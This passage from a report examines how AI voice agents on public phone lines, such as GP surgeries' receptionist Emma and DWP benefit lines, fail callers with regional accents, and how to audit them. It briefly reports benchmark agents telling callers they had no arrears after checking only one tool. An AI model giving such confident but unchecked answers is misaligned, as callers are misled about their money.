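The commercial tasks are another limit, because exchanging a jigsaw has little in common with reporting a missing pension payment. In the conference talk *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild*, Ray attributes 94.8% of failures to general conversational skills rather than knowledge of a particular business. If so, a benefits line should expect the same kinds of failure, but it can't assume the same rate. In *DUPLEXWORLD*, one system's completion rate ranged from 20% to 67% between subjects, while the ranking of the systems barely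 changed. A commercial test may therefore be a better guide to which agent to try first than to how many callers that agent will fail.

### Newer models and human voices

Newer models still fail many simulated calls. Bhosale and colleagues tested five commercial systems in August 2026 on banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and street directions, and the best completed 49% of the tasks. *VAmoS Part Deux*, published in September 2026, reported completion rates from 17% to 45%. Nine of the systems completed fewer than 5% of calls with a television on in the background, which is common in the homes of people who ring a benefits line. Some failures had nothing to do with hearing, such as when agents told callers they had no arrears because one tool showed a zero, without checking the one that held their payment arrangements.

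In *Jarvis*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the same speech model but replaced the software that tracks a caller's requests while the agent works on them. The number of original τ-Voice tasks completed rose from 29 to 192 out of 278, or 69%. Much of the improvement available to voice agents may therefore come from better handling of requests. The total doesn't show whether callers with accents gained as much as others. The benchmark has also changed since March. Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, a Chinese-language leaderboard, uses a revised version called τ-Voice 2.0, so a buyer should ask which version a supplier's score comes from.

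Tests with human voices avoid the problem of synthetic accents but have other limits. Lin and colleagues used recordings of 12 people, including some whose first language was Korean or Russian, and the best system completed 60% of the requests. Twelve speakers are too few to compare accents, and because the speech was recorded in advance, the test can't show what happens when an agent asks someone to repeat a postcode. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, people talk to the agents live. Success rates range from 57% to 95%, but the tasks are simple.

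GPT-Realtime-1.5 took part in four of these tests, and its results show how much the task matters:

| Test | Voices | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Voice, all difficulties combined | Synthetic | 35% |
| *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* | Recorded people | 60% |
| *EVA-Bench*, clean sound | Synthetic | 74% |
| *Speech Agent Arena* | Live people | 85% |

A supplier could truthfully quote any of these figures, but none of them shows how well the model would perform with Bradford pensioners. An agency can find that out only by testing the model with real callers on its own line.

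### Giving up

Simulated callers keep trying after real people would hang up, so they don't show how often people give up on a call. Studies of voice assistant users give a better idea of how repeated failure affects people.

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed and interviewed 215 people from four American communities: African Americans in Atlanta, Creole and French speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Hispanic people in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson. When a device misunderstood them, 83% repeated themselves, 27% imitated the assistant's way of speaking and 22% asked someone else to operate it. In the three communities where the survey offered these answers, 73% spoke louder and 71% slowed down.

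Half said they stopped using the technology, including 80% of those in Tucson. Liang and Wassink interpret this to mean that they gave it up completely. But everyone in the study had reported using voice technology regularly, so some probably meant that they gave up on one device or request. The participants were volunteers, and the average age in each community was between 23 and 34, so the figures provide little evidence about pensioners.

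Mengesha and colleagues had 30 African Americans keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Of these participants, 28 said they had changed the way they spoke to make it work, and 23 felt frustrated when it failed. These shares are probably higher than in the general population, because the researchers chose people who already believed that the errors came from the way they spoke. The diaries are more useful for showing what the errors led to. One message conveyed the opposite of what its sender meant, and someone else lost a lot of time as a result.

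Changing how one speaks takes effort and may not work. A caller who slows down leaves longer pauses, so the line is more likely to cut her off. Having to change can also be humiliating. One of Liang and Wassink's interviewees on the Gulf Coast described putting on a "white voice" for Siri, and one in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

Some people blame themselves even when they know the technology wasn't designed for them. Someone who thinks "what am I doing wrong", as one interviewee in Tucson put it, has little reason to complain to the agency, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a line works for everyone.

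Callers who give up on a public service phone line may have to travel a long way to an office or may receive no payment. If they ask a relative to call, they have to tell that person about their money or health, and the agency may refuse to deal with anyone but the claimant.

An agency can find people who have given up by listing calls that ended soon after the phone system failed to recognize an answer, then calling back a sample of the callers who never got through later. Staff should ask them what they wanted and whether they ever got it.

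## What has happened on public phone lines

In 2026, patients across South Yorkshire told local watchdogs that the AI receptionist at their doctor's surgery could not understand them. Many of the complaints concerned Emma, a voice agent that the company QuantumLoopAI sells to general practitioner (GP) surgeries. The watchdogs, Healthwatch Doncaster and Healthwatch Rotherham, collect patients' views of health and care services. Their evidence covers what people do after a line fails them, which simulated calls leave out. It can't show how often the line fails, because someone whose call went smoothly has little reason to contact a watchdog.

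### How Emma takes a call

Emma (Enhanced Medical Management Assistant) is an AI receptionist that answers GP surgeries' calls for one million patients (NDTV, *Meet Emma, the AI receptionist who answers calls for one million patients*). It picks up at once, however many people ring, and asks each caller why they are calling. It then collects details, usually a name, date of birth and address, and sends the surgery a written request. According to Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a member of staff reads the request and decides what happens next, and a GP makes any medical decision.

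A garbled request should do less harm when a receptionist reads it than when a classifier acts alone, because she can call the patient back if the text makes no sense. But she also uses the text to judge how soon the patient needs an appointment, and she has no reason to check a wrong sentence that reads well.

Some installations may do more than take messages. *EMMA AI*, QuantumLoop Technologies' listing on a UK government marketplace, advertises automated triage, which sorts patients by urgency but leaves clinical decisions to professionals. Surgeries can customise the triage steps, so buyers need to ask what a misheard symptom would change at their practice.

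### What patients reported

The most common complaint in Healthwatch Doncaster's inquiries was that the phone system had trouble with the Yorkshire accent. People said they had to keep repeating themselves. One woman could not get her answers across in four calls and nearly gave up. A practice manager said the system at her surgery could not recognise a patient's postcode. People at more than one surgery reported each problem the watchdog describes, so one bad phone or one badly configured surgery is unlikely to be the cause.

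When the system can't make out a word, it asks the caller to spell it, and may then ask for the phonetic alphabet, as in "M for Mike". This is reasonable because a misheard medicine could lead to the wrong drug, and medicines were the detail that voice agents captured worst in τ-Elicitation's simulated calls. But most patients can't spell their medicines, and very few know the phonetic alphabet. Healthwatch Doncaster points out that people with the strongest accents and people whose names are uncommon in English are the most likely to face these requests. Even if they all get through, their calls are harder than everyone else's.

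Another patient needed a same-day appointment, but the surgery's app offered her one a week away, so she rang. The phone system could not make out what she was saying and went on repeating itself. She was in a lot of pain and began to cry. After she explained her symptoms, the system told her to go to A&E, the hospital emergency department, and she hung up. That may have been the right advice, or the system may have misunderstood her symptoms, but the surgery's reports would count the call as answered either way.

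Healthwatch Rotherham heard similar accounts. Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026) quotes Healthwatch's manager, Kym Gleeson, as saying that accents vary a good deal across South Yorkshire and that the system could not always identify why people with broad accents were ringing. Some patients had gone to the surgery in person because they no longer felt comfortable using the phone. Another patient, quoted in The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*, said they hung up and did not bother trying to book.

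Some complaints about AI receptionists involve callers who don't know how to use the system or what to say to it, a problem that even perfect speech recognition would not solve. In Healthwatch Rotherham's *You said, we did July 2026* (2026), a relative says the system excludes an elderly mother because she doesn't know how to use it. Older patients told Healthwatch Doncaster that they found the questions hard to follow, and several were frightened of saying the wrong thing and being cut off.

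### The patient recovering from a stroke

The clearest case of a disability making the system unusable is that of a woman in South Yorkshire whose stroke had left her speech fragmented and affected her right side. According to The Next Web, her surgery's AI receptionist could not understand her. It also asked her to stop using speakerphone, which she relied on because she could hold the phone with only one hand. After several attempts to book an appointment, she registered with another practice. The surgery has since withdrawn the system.

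The request not to use speakerphone makes technical sense because a distant microphone picks up more sound from the room and less of the voice. But the request removed this caller's only comfortable way of making the call. A laboratory test with a headset microphone would have missed this problem.

Her surgery also could not easily have looked up how well software handles speech like hers, because neither of the two collections of disabled people's speech discussed earlier provides an error rate for people who have had a stroke.

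### The queue at the door

One surgery brought in Emma because it was losing receptionists faster than it could replace them. Healthwatch Doncaster reports that patients' efforts to get round Emma then made the service worse for people who could use it.

Patients who couldn't use Emma waited at the surgery for it to open at eight. They took the same-day appointments while other patients were still answering Emma's questions. By the time the phone callers reached the front of the queue, no appointments were left, and they accused those who had come in person of queue jumping. Aggression towards the receptionists rose sharply. The surgery then stopped taking same-day bookings in person, which closed the one route that had worked for patients who couldn't manage the phone. It has now turned Emma off, but it still can't keep its staff.

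An audit of only the two groups' phone calls would have given a misleading picture of this surgery. Some callers got no appointment even though the software understood them, while others got one at the desk after the software had failed them. Task completion on the phone might have looked equal, or even better for people with strong accents if the worst-served among them had stopped calling.

Other surgeries told the watchdog that they got fewer calls after the change but the front desk got busier, and that they had to move staff downstairs. A manager who looked only at the phone figures could see the drop in calls as a success. Counting people at the desk before and after a launch is an easy way to avoid this mistake.

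### Surgeries that stopped and surgeries that carried on

Healthwatch Doncaster describes four surgeries that tried Emma or a similar system. Rory Cellan-Jones, a journalist, describes a fifth, his own surgery in West London, in *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*

| Surgery | Problem reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed; patients had complained that they couldn't get through by phone | None | Kept, and going well |
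| Unnamed; short of receptionists | Patients couldn't use it and queued at the door | Switched off |
| Sheffield | It did not work for patients | Switched off |
| Barnsley | The local accent caused real problems, and staff morale collapsed | Kept |
| Gordon House, West London | Wrong words, no follow-up questions, frustrated patients | Gave notice |

Whether a surgery keeps or drops the system is a poor measure of how well the system handles accents. The surgery in Barnsley, Yorkshire, had clear trouble with the accent, and early on its manager was keen to stop using the system. Six months in, she said she would adopt it again, knowing what she knew by then. One of the surgeries that dropped the system is about 150 miles from Yorkshire.

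Gordon House had strong reasons to want Emma to work. Its receptionists took 350 to 400 calls a day, and the practice had lost five of the last six it had recruited. About 25 people called at exactly eight each morning, and each call took five minutes. Emma ended this rush, which had taken up about two hours of staff time each day. According to Cellan-Jones, the practice had also prepared carefully by speaking to other large practices that had succeeded with Emma, setting up a trial number and training its staff.

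The first problems were in the requests that Emma passed to the receptionists. It recorded the name Peter as "Pizza". When patients asked for medication, it did not ask which one, so a receptionist had to ring them back. Better speech recognition would fix the first fault but not the second. More and more patients then learned that they could reach a person by refusing to talk to Emma, and the phone queues built up again. Patients also began turning up in the hope of an appointment, as they had in South Yorkshire. The practice decided to use a break clause and leave in two months.

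Healthwatch Doncaster thinks results depend mainly on the work a surgery puts in. It believes someone has to read the system's output, find the errors, ask for changes and check that they worked, which is realistically a full-time job. The surgeries that did well had given someone this task, and those where patients were still struggling after six months had not. This explanation is plausible, but the surgeries also differed in their patients and staffing, and there are too few of them to separate these causes.

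This remedy is expensive, because a surgery would pay roughly two salaries for the system and a full-time reviewer. One practice manager said the system alone cost as much as a full-time employee, and that she would rather have had the employee. Another surgery told its patients in writing that the system cost more than a receptionist. Neither surgery had cut a reception post, so saving money does not seem to have been the motive for adopting the system.

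### The supplier's reply

QuantumLoopAI says it designed and trained Emma to understand a wide range of accents and dialects. It also says that Emma transfers a call to the reception team if it can't understand the patient, and that callers can ask for a member of staff at any time. Tech Times UK reported the company's claims that feedback has been overwhelmingly positive and that more than 90% of callers noticed a better service.

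Training on many accents is a reason to expect Emma to work well, but a surgery in Barnsley still needs to know how often Emma gets a Barnsley postcode right.

The promised transfer does not happen when a wrong transcript makes sense, because the software then detects no error. Patients can also ask for a person, but each surgery sets how many times they must ask before Emma puts the call through. A patient who asks once, hears another question and hangs up would not think she could reach staff at any time, even though the company's statement was accurate.

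The figure of more than 90% depends on which patients the company surveyed. Suppose 1,000 patients call, 100 give up, and a survey reaches only the other 900. If 820 of those say the service improved, the survey result is 91%, but only 82% of all callers reported an improvement.

The supplier, QuantumLoop Technologies, gives surgeries a lot of data, though much of it doesn't measure disparities between callers. Its dashboard covers call volumes, answer times, abandoned calls, transfers, repeat callers and patients' ages, and the company lists date and surgery as the filters. Without an age filter, a surgery will find it hard to see whether patients over 75 ring back more often than others. The company also guarantees that Emma will answer within three rings, and it equates answering every call with "zero missed patient contact", a definition that would not count the woman who hung up in tears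 as a missed contact.

The supplier keeps call recordings for 30 days by default, while transcripts can last for up to eight years. Once a recording is deleted, nobody can check the transcript against what the patient said. If a patient complains of being misheard, the surgery therefore has only about a month from the date of the call to listen to it, unless it has paid for longer storage.

### Patients who prefer it

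Many patients, often younger ones, told Healthwatch Doncaster that Emma suits them far better than the old system. They ring, say what they need and wait for someone to get back to them, without queueing or having to ring at eight in the morning. Some would rather not explain themselves to a person. Gleeson also called it a good system in the sense that it had sped up calls overall, though she said some people worried about giving their details to an AI.

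The old phone line also failed patients, which matters to any judgement of Emma. At the surgery where the system is going well, difficulty getting through on the phone had been the top complaint in every patient survey. A patient with a strong accent who spent 40 minutes on hold before Emma was introduced may be better off now even if she has to repeat herself twice, but she is worse off if she never gets through. No published figures show which outcome is more common.

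### The benefits department's line

Far more people reach a voice agent through the benefits system, where the DWP line takes about a million calls a month. Jean's call at the start was modelled on this line. DWP's *Conversational Platform* gives three results without defining any of them: "97% speech recognition success", a 9% increase in deflection and a 21% increase in calls routed correctly first time.

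The 97% could refer to words, which would mean a word error rate of 3%. That would be a very good result, less than a quarter of the 12.9% average on simulated telephone audio in the NatWest test. It is possible because answers to "What are you calling about today?" tend to be short and predictable.

The figure could also refer to whole answers. If failures are independent, a call with three spoken answers would then have about a 91% chance of having no failures (0.97³), and about 87,000 calls in every million would have at least one.

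The figure could also mean only that the software produced text it could use 97% of the time, whether or not the text was right. By that standard, "My Pension Credit's now come" would count as a success. A buyer who sees such a figure in a sales document should ask what the supplier counted and who judged whether each item was correct.

The routing figure is equally hard to interpret without a starting point. If 60% of calls had previously gone to the right team, an increase of 21% would bring the share to 73%, and one of 21 percentage points would bring it to 81%. Either would be a substantial improvement on the old keypad menus, but could still leave out the people the software understands worst.

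DWP describes deflection as the most effective way to reduce costs, but it helps callers only if the website or recorded answer deals with their problem. A call that ends after the system misrecognises the caller's speech and directs them to GOV.UK also raises the deflection figure.

To build the list of intents, DWP recorded and analysed 80,000 caller utterances from one week of calls to all the benefit lines in the project. The department calls them "fully representative" of the people who rang that week, but this describes who was in the data, not how well the system understood them. A group that makes 1% of calls would have supplied about 800 utterances. If there were 40 intents, that would be an average of 20 for each, which is a small number of examples of how the group's members describe a missing payment. The data also leaves out anyone who heard the question and hung up without speaking.

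DWP also states that the data contain no sensitive attributes, such as ethnicity or disability. This protects callers' privacy but prevents the department from calculating success rates for those groups from the utterances alone. DWP has published no results by accent, age or disability. It completed an equality analysis, but the public record does not include the findings.

The department already has much of what it would need to find out. It stores call audio and a log of each step, and produces detailed reports of what callers said and how the line responded. It tunes the speech recognition every month. If the reports rely on the software's transcripts, they will repeat its mistakes, so someone would need to listen to a sample of the audio. Comparing the Pension Credit line with lines for working-age benefits would also give a rough idea of any gap by age, without asking callers about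 themselves.

### The contract for a successor

In January 2026 the department invited bids for a new system to do the same job. DWP's *Conversational AI Platform* (2026) values the contract at £19.5 million before VAT and gives a term of 6 July 2026 to 2030, which DWP can extend to 2032. If the value covers all six years and calls stay at a million a month, DWP would pay about 27p a call. At that price even a small rise in deflection could save money, whereas the surgeries in South Yorkshire were paying at least as much as they would for a receptionist.

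DWP planned to shortlist up to five suppliers by scoring their accounts of three earlier projects. Tuning and continuous improvement, the part most likely to cover work on accents, counted for 12.5% of that score. It would then divide each remaining bidder's whole-life cost by its quality score and choose the lowest result. Suppose one bid costs £18 million and scores 90, and another costs £14.25 million and scores 75:

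£18,000,000 / 90 = £200,000 per point

£14,250,000 / 75 = £190,000 per point

The second bid wins despite its lower quality, provided it meets the minimum scores. Better recognition of regional accents could change the result only if it earned enough quality points. DWP set out the weightings for those points in a separate document for bidders.

DWP expected to choose a supplier on 1 June 2026. The government's procurement page for its *Conversational AI Platform* (2025) lists no award, and the latest entry is the tender notice of 2 January 2026. If the supplier changes, the 97% figure will be out of date and DWP will need to measure the new system.

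### The US Social Security line

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) automates phone calls on a much larger scale. In the 2025 fiscal year, automation handled 37% of the calls to its national number, slightly more than staff did, and callers abandoned another 24%.

In December 2025 the agency's inspector general reported the long waits for callbacks described earlier. Critics such as the agency's former head Martin O'Malley complain that callers get stuck in repetitive exchanges with a chatbot.

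These are general service failures. A caller with a standard accent can also wait two hours or get stuck with a chatbot, and neither the audit's totals nor O'Malley's complaint shows whether callers with other accents fare worse. Callers can also get poor service without any voice agent, as auditors found on two US tax lines.

SSA could check whether accent makes a difference by comparing the accents in a sample of calls where the automation failed to recognise an answer with those in a random sample of all calls. If callers with Spanish accents made 10% of all calls but 25% of the failed ones, SSA would have reason to investigate the recogniser.

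### When the line speaks the wrong language

On Washington State's driver licensing line, callers who chose the Spanish option heard English spoken with a Spanish accent. A synthetic voice made for Spanish will read English text with Spanish sounds, so the agency or its supplier had probably set the voice to Spanish and left the words in English. The fault was in the system's own speech, so it is not evidence of how well the line understood Spanish speakers. It does show poor testing, because one call by anyone who spoke Spanish would have exposed it.

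In Healthwatch Rotherham's *You said, we did August 2026* (2026), a man complains that his wife, who speaks Urdu and no English, could not get through to a receptionist when she rang their GP. The phone system, Emma, told her it was available only in English. When he tried it himself, it acknowledged that he spoke Urdu but said it could currently speak only English.

QuantumLoopAI says that Emma supports 17 languages besides English. Urdu may not be one of them, or the surgery may not have switched it on. Healthwatch Doncaster found one surgery where nobody knew whether anyone had ever used the language function. The right to ask for a member of staff is little use to callers who can't ask in a language the system accepts.

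Used properly, the function could help patients who speak little English. At present, a relative often has to ring for them. The relative may not know the patient's medical history, and the patient may not want to tell them about the problem. With a line that worked in Urdu, a patient who speaks it could describe her symptoms herself, and the doctor would receive an account in English. Before relying on the function, a surgery would have to test recognition and translation in each language, since an error in either could give the doctor the wrong symptom.

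### How strong the evidence is

The complaints from South Yorkshire are good evidence that the problem exists, because two watchdogs heard them separately and practice managers confirmed them. The Barnsley manager's account is especially credible because she kept the system and had no reason to exaggerate its trouble with the accent. This evidence doesn't show how often the system fails, or that it fails more often for people with Yorkshire accents than for other callers to the same surgeries, although the number who blamed their accent makes that likely.

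Withdrawals are easier to verify but harder to interpret. At least three surgeries have dropped Emma or a similar system, or given notice. The surgery that the stroke patient left may be a fourth, or it may be one of the two that Healthwatch Doncaster describes. It is unclear how many surgeries in South Yorkshire use such software, so the share that has withdrawn is unknown. Each GP surgery also makes its own decision, and the local NHS planning body can't order one to start or stop using the software.

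The published rates are the weakest evidence on accent, even though they look the most precise. DWP's 97%, QuantumLoopAI's 90% and SSA's 37% measure different things, and none of them shows how results differ between groups of callers.

The only evidence that people have gone without a service is a few individual accounts. One patient stopped trying to book, others found no same-day appointments left, and the woman recovering from a stroke had to change practice to get an appointment. No account from these lines links a stopped benefit payment or a missed diagnosis to a misheard word. This is only slightly reassuring, because the agency's records would seldom reveal such a case. Healthwatch Doncaster found that almost no surgery counts the callers who give up.

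## Running an audit

An agency needs a planned test to learn how often a phone line fails each group of callers, because complaints show only that it is failing someone. For example, the owner of Jean's benefits line might want to know whether pensioners with Bradford accents complete their calls as often as other pensioners. The order of the work matters, because good statistics can't correct for testing the wrong people.

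### Groups and tasks

The auditor starts by listing the people who phone, or who would phone if the line worked for them. Claim records show ages, areas and preferred languages. Advisers and front desk staff know who struggles, including people who have stopped phoning. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) sets out a minimum audit for speech software, in which researchers write down the setting, language varieties, expected users and level of risk before they choose any test material. Without this step, a team may test only the groups for which it already has recordings.

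Speakers should describe their own speech, since living in Bradford doesn't mean someone has a Bradford accent. An audit can ask where they grew up, which language they learned first and whether a health condition affects their voice. No agency can test every combination of accent, age and disability, so it has to choose those with the most callers or the most at stake. Herron and colleagues suggest merging very small groups into an "other" category, though that category may not describe any of its members well. They also suggest a way to check the choice of speakers. Voices change little in middle age, so a large gap in results between two middle-aged age bands suggests that the bands differ in something besides age.

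The tasks should cover the most common reasons for calling and those where a failure would harm the caller most. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* adds indirect requests, language switching, and requests the system should refuse.

The audit's instructions should not tell participants what words to use. If a card says "Report a missing Pension Credit payment", most people will read it back in standard English. The auditor could instead give a participant a mocked-up bank statement with Tuesday's payment missing and ask her to ring about it. She may say "It were due Tuesday", which is the kind of speech the audit needs to test.

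### Where the speech comes from

| Source | Realism | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real calls | Highest, but leaves out people who no longer ring | Recordings contain health, money and identity details | Cheap to collect, expensive to transcribe and label |
| Recruited callers | Real voices and phones, invented problems | Manageable, with consent and made-up accounts | Highest per call |
| Actors | Clear, practised speech and sometimes an imitated accent | Few difficulties | Moderate |
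| Synthetic voices | Lowest, especially for rare accents and disabilities | Few difficulties, unless copied from real people | Lowest per call |

Real calls are the best material for testing a recogniser, but they are less useful for testing a new voice agent, because a recording has no answers to questions that weren't part of the original call. The agency also rarely knows which group a recorded caller belongs to.

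Recruited callers can respond to the agent, so they should supply the main result. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (Ngueajio and Washington, 2022) describes a small study in which 20 Portuguese speakers read sentences to Siri or Google Assistant and had up to three attempts at each. Speakers with regional accents needed almost twice as many attempts as the others. It is worth counting attempts in an audit too, but without having callers read from a script.

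Actors are useful for rehearsing an audit, but their results can be misleading as evidence because trained speakers articulate clearly. In an early audit, two recognisers did best on General American speakers, all of whom were voice professionals. Ngueajio and Washington suggest that the speakers' clear articulation was one reason. An audit that used actors for one group and ordinary callers for another would have the same problem.

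Synthetic voices are the cheapest source of test recordings and the easiest to misuse. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) calculated how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate a recogniser's error rate as well as a synthetic test set does. They had software read 507 Turkish sentences that volunteers had already recorded. With one program's stock voices, the 507 synthetic recordings were worth about 9 real ones. The best set copied each volunteer's voice and added the sound quality and background noise of the original recording. It was worth 122 real recordings (95% interval 49 to 239), or 70 when the team used a larger panel of recognisers.

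The program that imitated the volunteers' voices most closely also came closest to reproducing which sentences were hard to recognise. But its speech was so easy to recognise overall that the error rate came out about 10 points too low, and the set was only as useful as 3 recordings. Synthetic speech can therefore help an auditor find sentences to test with real people, but it is a poor guide to the size of a gap. Copying voices also requires recordings of real people from each group, which removes much of the saving.

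The error can be larger still for speakers who don't sound like typical adults. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), one model had an error rate of 2.1% on synthetic children's speech and 16.4% on real children's speech. The model was trained on similar synthetic speech, which probably widened the difference. Stock voices also leave out many accents. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) found that the only African voices from one supplier, ElevenLabs, were Nigerian. Ray and colleagues used ElevenLabs software for the callers in τ-Voice.

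### Telephone audio

Recruited callers should dial the real line from their own phones. If the auditor has only studio recordings, software can simulate the phone network's effect on them. A narrow-band call carries roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, according to *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026), so it loses some low frequencies as well as the high ones.

Simulating a phone line only by filtering out high frequencies may make the test too easy. In *Factors affecting ASR performance*, Basu, K J and colleagues (2026) tested Hindi speech with several kinds of simulated phone sound. Removing the high frequencies barely changed the error rate, but adding the compression used by 2G mobile phones clearly raised it. Software that restores poor recordings made the speech sound better to people but caused more recognition errors, so an auditor shouldn't clean up the sound unless the live line does the same.

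Simulated calls only approximate real ones. *Responsible ASR* (Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested widely used recognisers on real phone conversations in Hindi and Indian-accented English and found their performance "suboptimal across the board". The software should also receive audio at the pace of a live call. In the NatWest test, this sharply raised one model's errors for Scottish speakers.

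### A fair transcript

Scoring a recogniser requires an accurate transcript of what the caller said, and professional transcribers often can't produce one when the dialect is unfamiliar. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) played everyday African American English to court reporters in Philadelphia, whose certification requires at least 95% accuracy. On average, the reporters got 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of whole sentences right, according to the lead author's summary (Language Jones, *Testifying While Black*).

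Some of the errors changed the facts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) gives the example "That cop partner been got transferred", in which a stressed "been" means the transfer happened long ago. One court reporter mistook "been" for a man's name and wrote "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred".

Competent transcribers also follow different conventions. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four professional transcripts of the same ten hours of African American English. Scoring one human transcript against another gave "error rates" of about 10% to 20%. The choice of human reference could also raise or lower a recogniser's measured error rate by 5%. The transcripts differed partly in whether they included false starts and words such as "um", and partly in grammar, since one company told transcribers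 in its guide both to use standard English conventions and to preserve what the speaker said.

In a fair procedure, two people who know the dialect transcribe the recordings separately, without seeing the software's transcript, and a third person settles their differences. They follow a written rule to keep dialect forms, such as "were" in "It were due Tuesday". The auditor should also publish how often the first two disagreed for each group. If they disagreed on 4% of words from other pensioners but 12% from Bradford pensioners, some of the apparent gap in the recogniser's accuracy may come from the human transcripts.

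### Testing whole calls

Each recruited caller rings a copy of the phone line that uses invented accounts, so a mistake can't stop anyone's real payment. The auditor wrote the tasks, so she knows the correct postcode and reason for each call and can check whether the system got them right without a full transcript.

An auditor shouldn't rely on callers to say whether their calls succeeded. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, simulated callers thought they had got what they wanted in 2,072 calls, but 54% of those calls had failed. A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" can't see whether the agent has recorded it.

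Auditors should pay callers for taking part, whether or not they complete the task, and tell them they may hang up whenever they would on an ordinary call. Otherwise callers will stay on the line out of politeness, and the audit will miss cases where they would have given up. Callers also learn as they go, so the order of the tasks should vary. If the audit compares two suppliers, half the callers should start with each.

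One attempt at each task isn't enough. *VAmoS Part Deux* ran every task three times, and a typical system passed some attempts and failed others on 45 of the 100 tasks. Changes in background noise between attempts explain some of this variation, but noise also varies between real calls.

Simulated callers can add to the evidence cheaply. In the same test, running the agent cost between 5 and 63 US cents a call, excluding phone charges and hosting. But simulated callers also make mistakes. Bogavelli and colleagues reran 12% of their calls, mostly because the simulated caller had not followed its instructions. *VAmoS Part Deux* discarded 402 of 4,200 calls because of faults in the test. An auditor needs to check for such faults before blaming the agent, and to discard faulty calls whether they passed or failed.

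### How many callers

Suppose 90% of other pensioners' calls succeed and 80% of Bradford pensioners' calls do. The number of independent calls needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real one. With these rates,

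n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 196

The audit therefore needs about 200 calls per group if every call comes from a different person. Several calls from Jean tell the auditor less than the same number from different people, because a system that mishears her once will probably do so again. The within-speaker correlation, ρ, measures this. At 0, one of Jean's calls gives no clue to her next, and at 1, all her calls end the same way. If each person makes m calls, the auditor multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five calls each and a correlation of 0.3,

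196 × (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 196 × 2.2 ≈ 430 calls

That takes 87 speakers in each group. The table shows what happens with other numbers of calls:

| Calls per speaker | Speakers per group | Total calls per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | 197 |
| 2 | 128 | 256 |
| 5 | 87 | 435 |
| 20 | 66 | 1,320 |

Increasing the calls per speaker from 5 to 20 triples the total number of calls but reduces the number of speakers needed per group by only 21. The audit needs at least 59 speakers per group, however many calls each person makes. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a pilot can provide a better estimate.

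Detecting a smaller gap takes far more speakers. To detect a difference between pass rates of 90% and 85%, still with five calls per speaker, the audit needs about 300 speakers per group. Measuring word error rate takes fewer speakers because it averages over many words instead of recording one pass or fail per call. In Herron and colleagues' example, about 35 speakers per group are enough to detect a 10-point gap when speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points.

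At a hypothetical fee of £30 per person, 87 callers in each of two groups would cost £5,220. Recruitment and staff time would add to that, but the fees are a tiny fraction of the £19.5 million contract for DWP's new system. A council may be unable to find 87 local people with aphasia, but it can still test ten, describe what happened to each of them, and pool results with other councils that use the same product.

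### Allowing for speaker and topic

Recruiting enough people doesn't make two groups alike. Bradford callers might have older phones or, by bad luck, receive more of the difficult tasks. A regression model estimates the difference between groups while allowing for such things. For completed calls, a suitable model is

log odds of completion = baseline + group + task + phone quality + speaker

The speaker term accounts for each person's own tendency to succeed or fail, so the model doesn't treat five calls from Jean as calls from five different people.

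Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, proposed a similar model for recognition errors:

log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group + topic + speaker

If the group term is 0.41 higher for Bradford callers, the system makes about 1.5 times as many errors per word on their speech (e^0.41 ≈ 1.5), after allowing for topic and individual differences.

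Ignoring which recordings come from the same speaker can produce gaps that don't exist. Liu and colleagues simulated two groups with identical true error rates and 100 speakers in each. The usual method, which treats every recording as independent, wrongly reported a significant gap in 42.6% of 1,000 trials. Their model, which accounts for the speaker, did so in 5.2%, close to the intended 5%. On real recordings of people reading books, the usual method found significantly fewer errors for men than for women in one test set and significantly more in another. Neither difference was significant when the model accounted for the speaker.

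For recent systems that invent text, the model has to be changed to treat added words separately from wrong and missing ones, as *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026) does. Wrong and missing words together can't outnumber the words the caller said, but a system can add any number of words.

A team without a statistician can use a permutation test. The team calculates the gap between groups, shuffles the group labels among the speakers thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled labels give a gap at least as large as the real one. In each shuffle, all of a speaker's recordings must get the same label. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) used this test on live voice models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's model answered 93.8% of questions correctly in General American accents and 88.1% in Mandarin accents, and fewer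 than one shuffle in a thousand gave a gap that large.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% when no group is worse off. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of reported gaps that are false. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest of ten with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%. She then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and reports that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value.

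### Reporting by group

An invented result for the Bradford audit might look like this:

| Group | Speakers | Calls | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other pensioners | 87 | 435 | 90% | 86% to 94% |
| Bradford accents | 87 | 435 | 80% | 74% to 86% |

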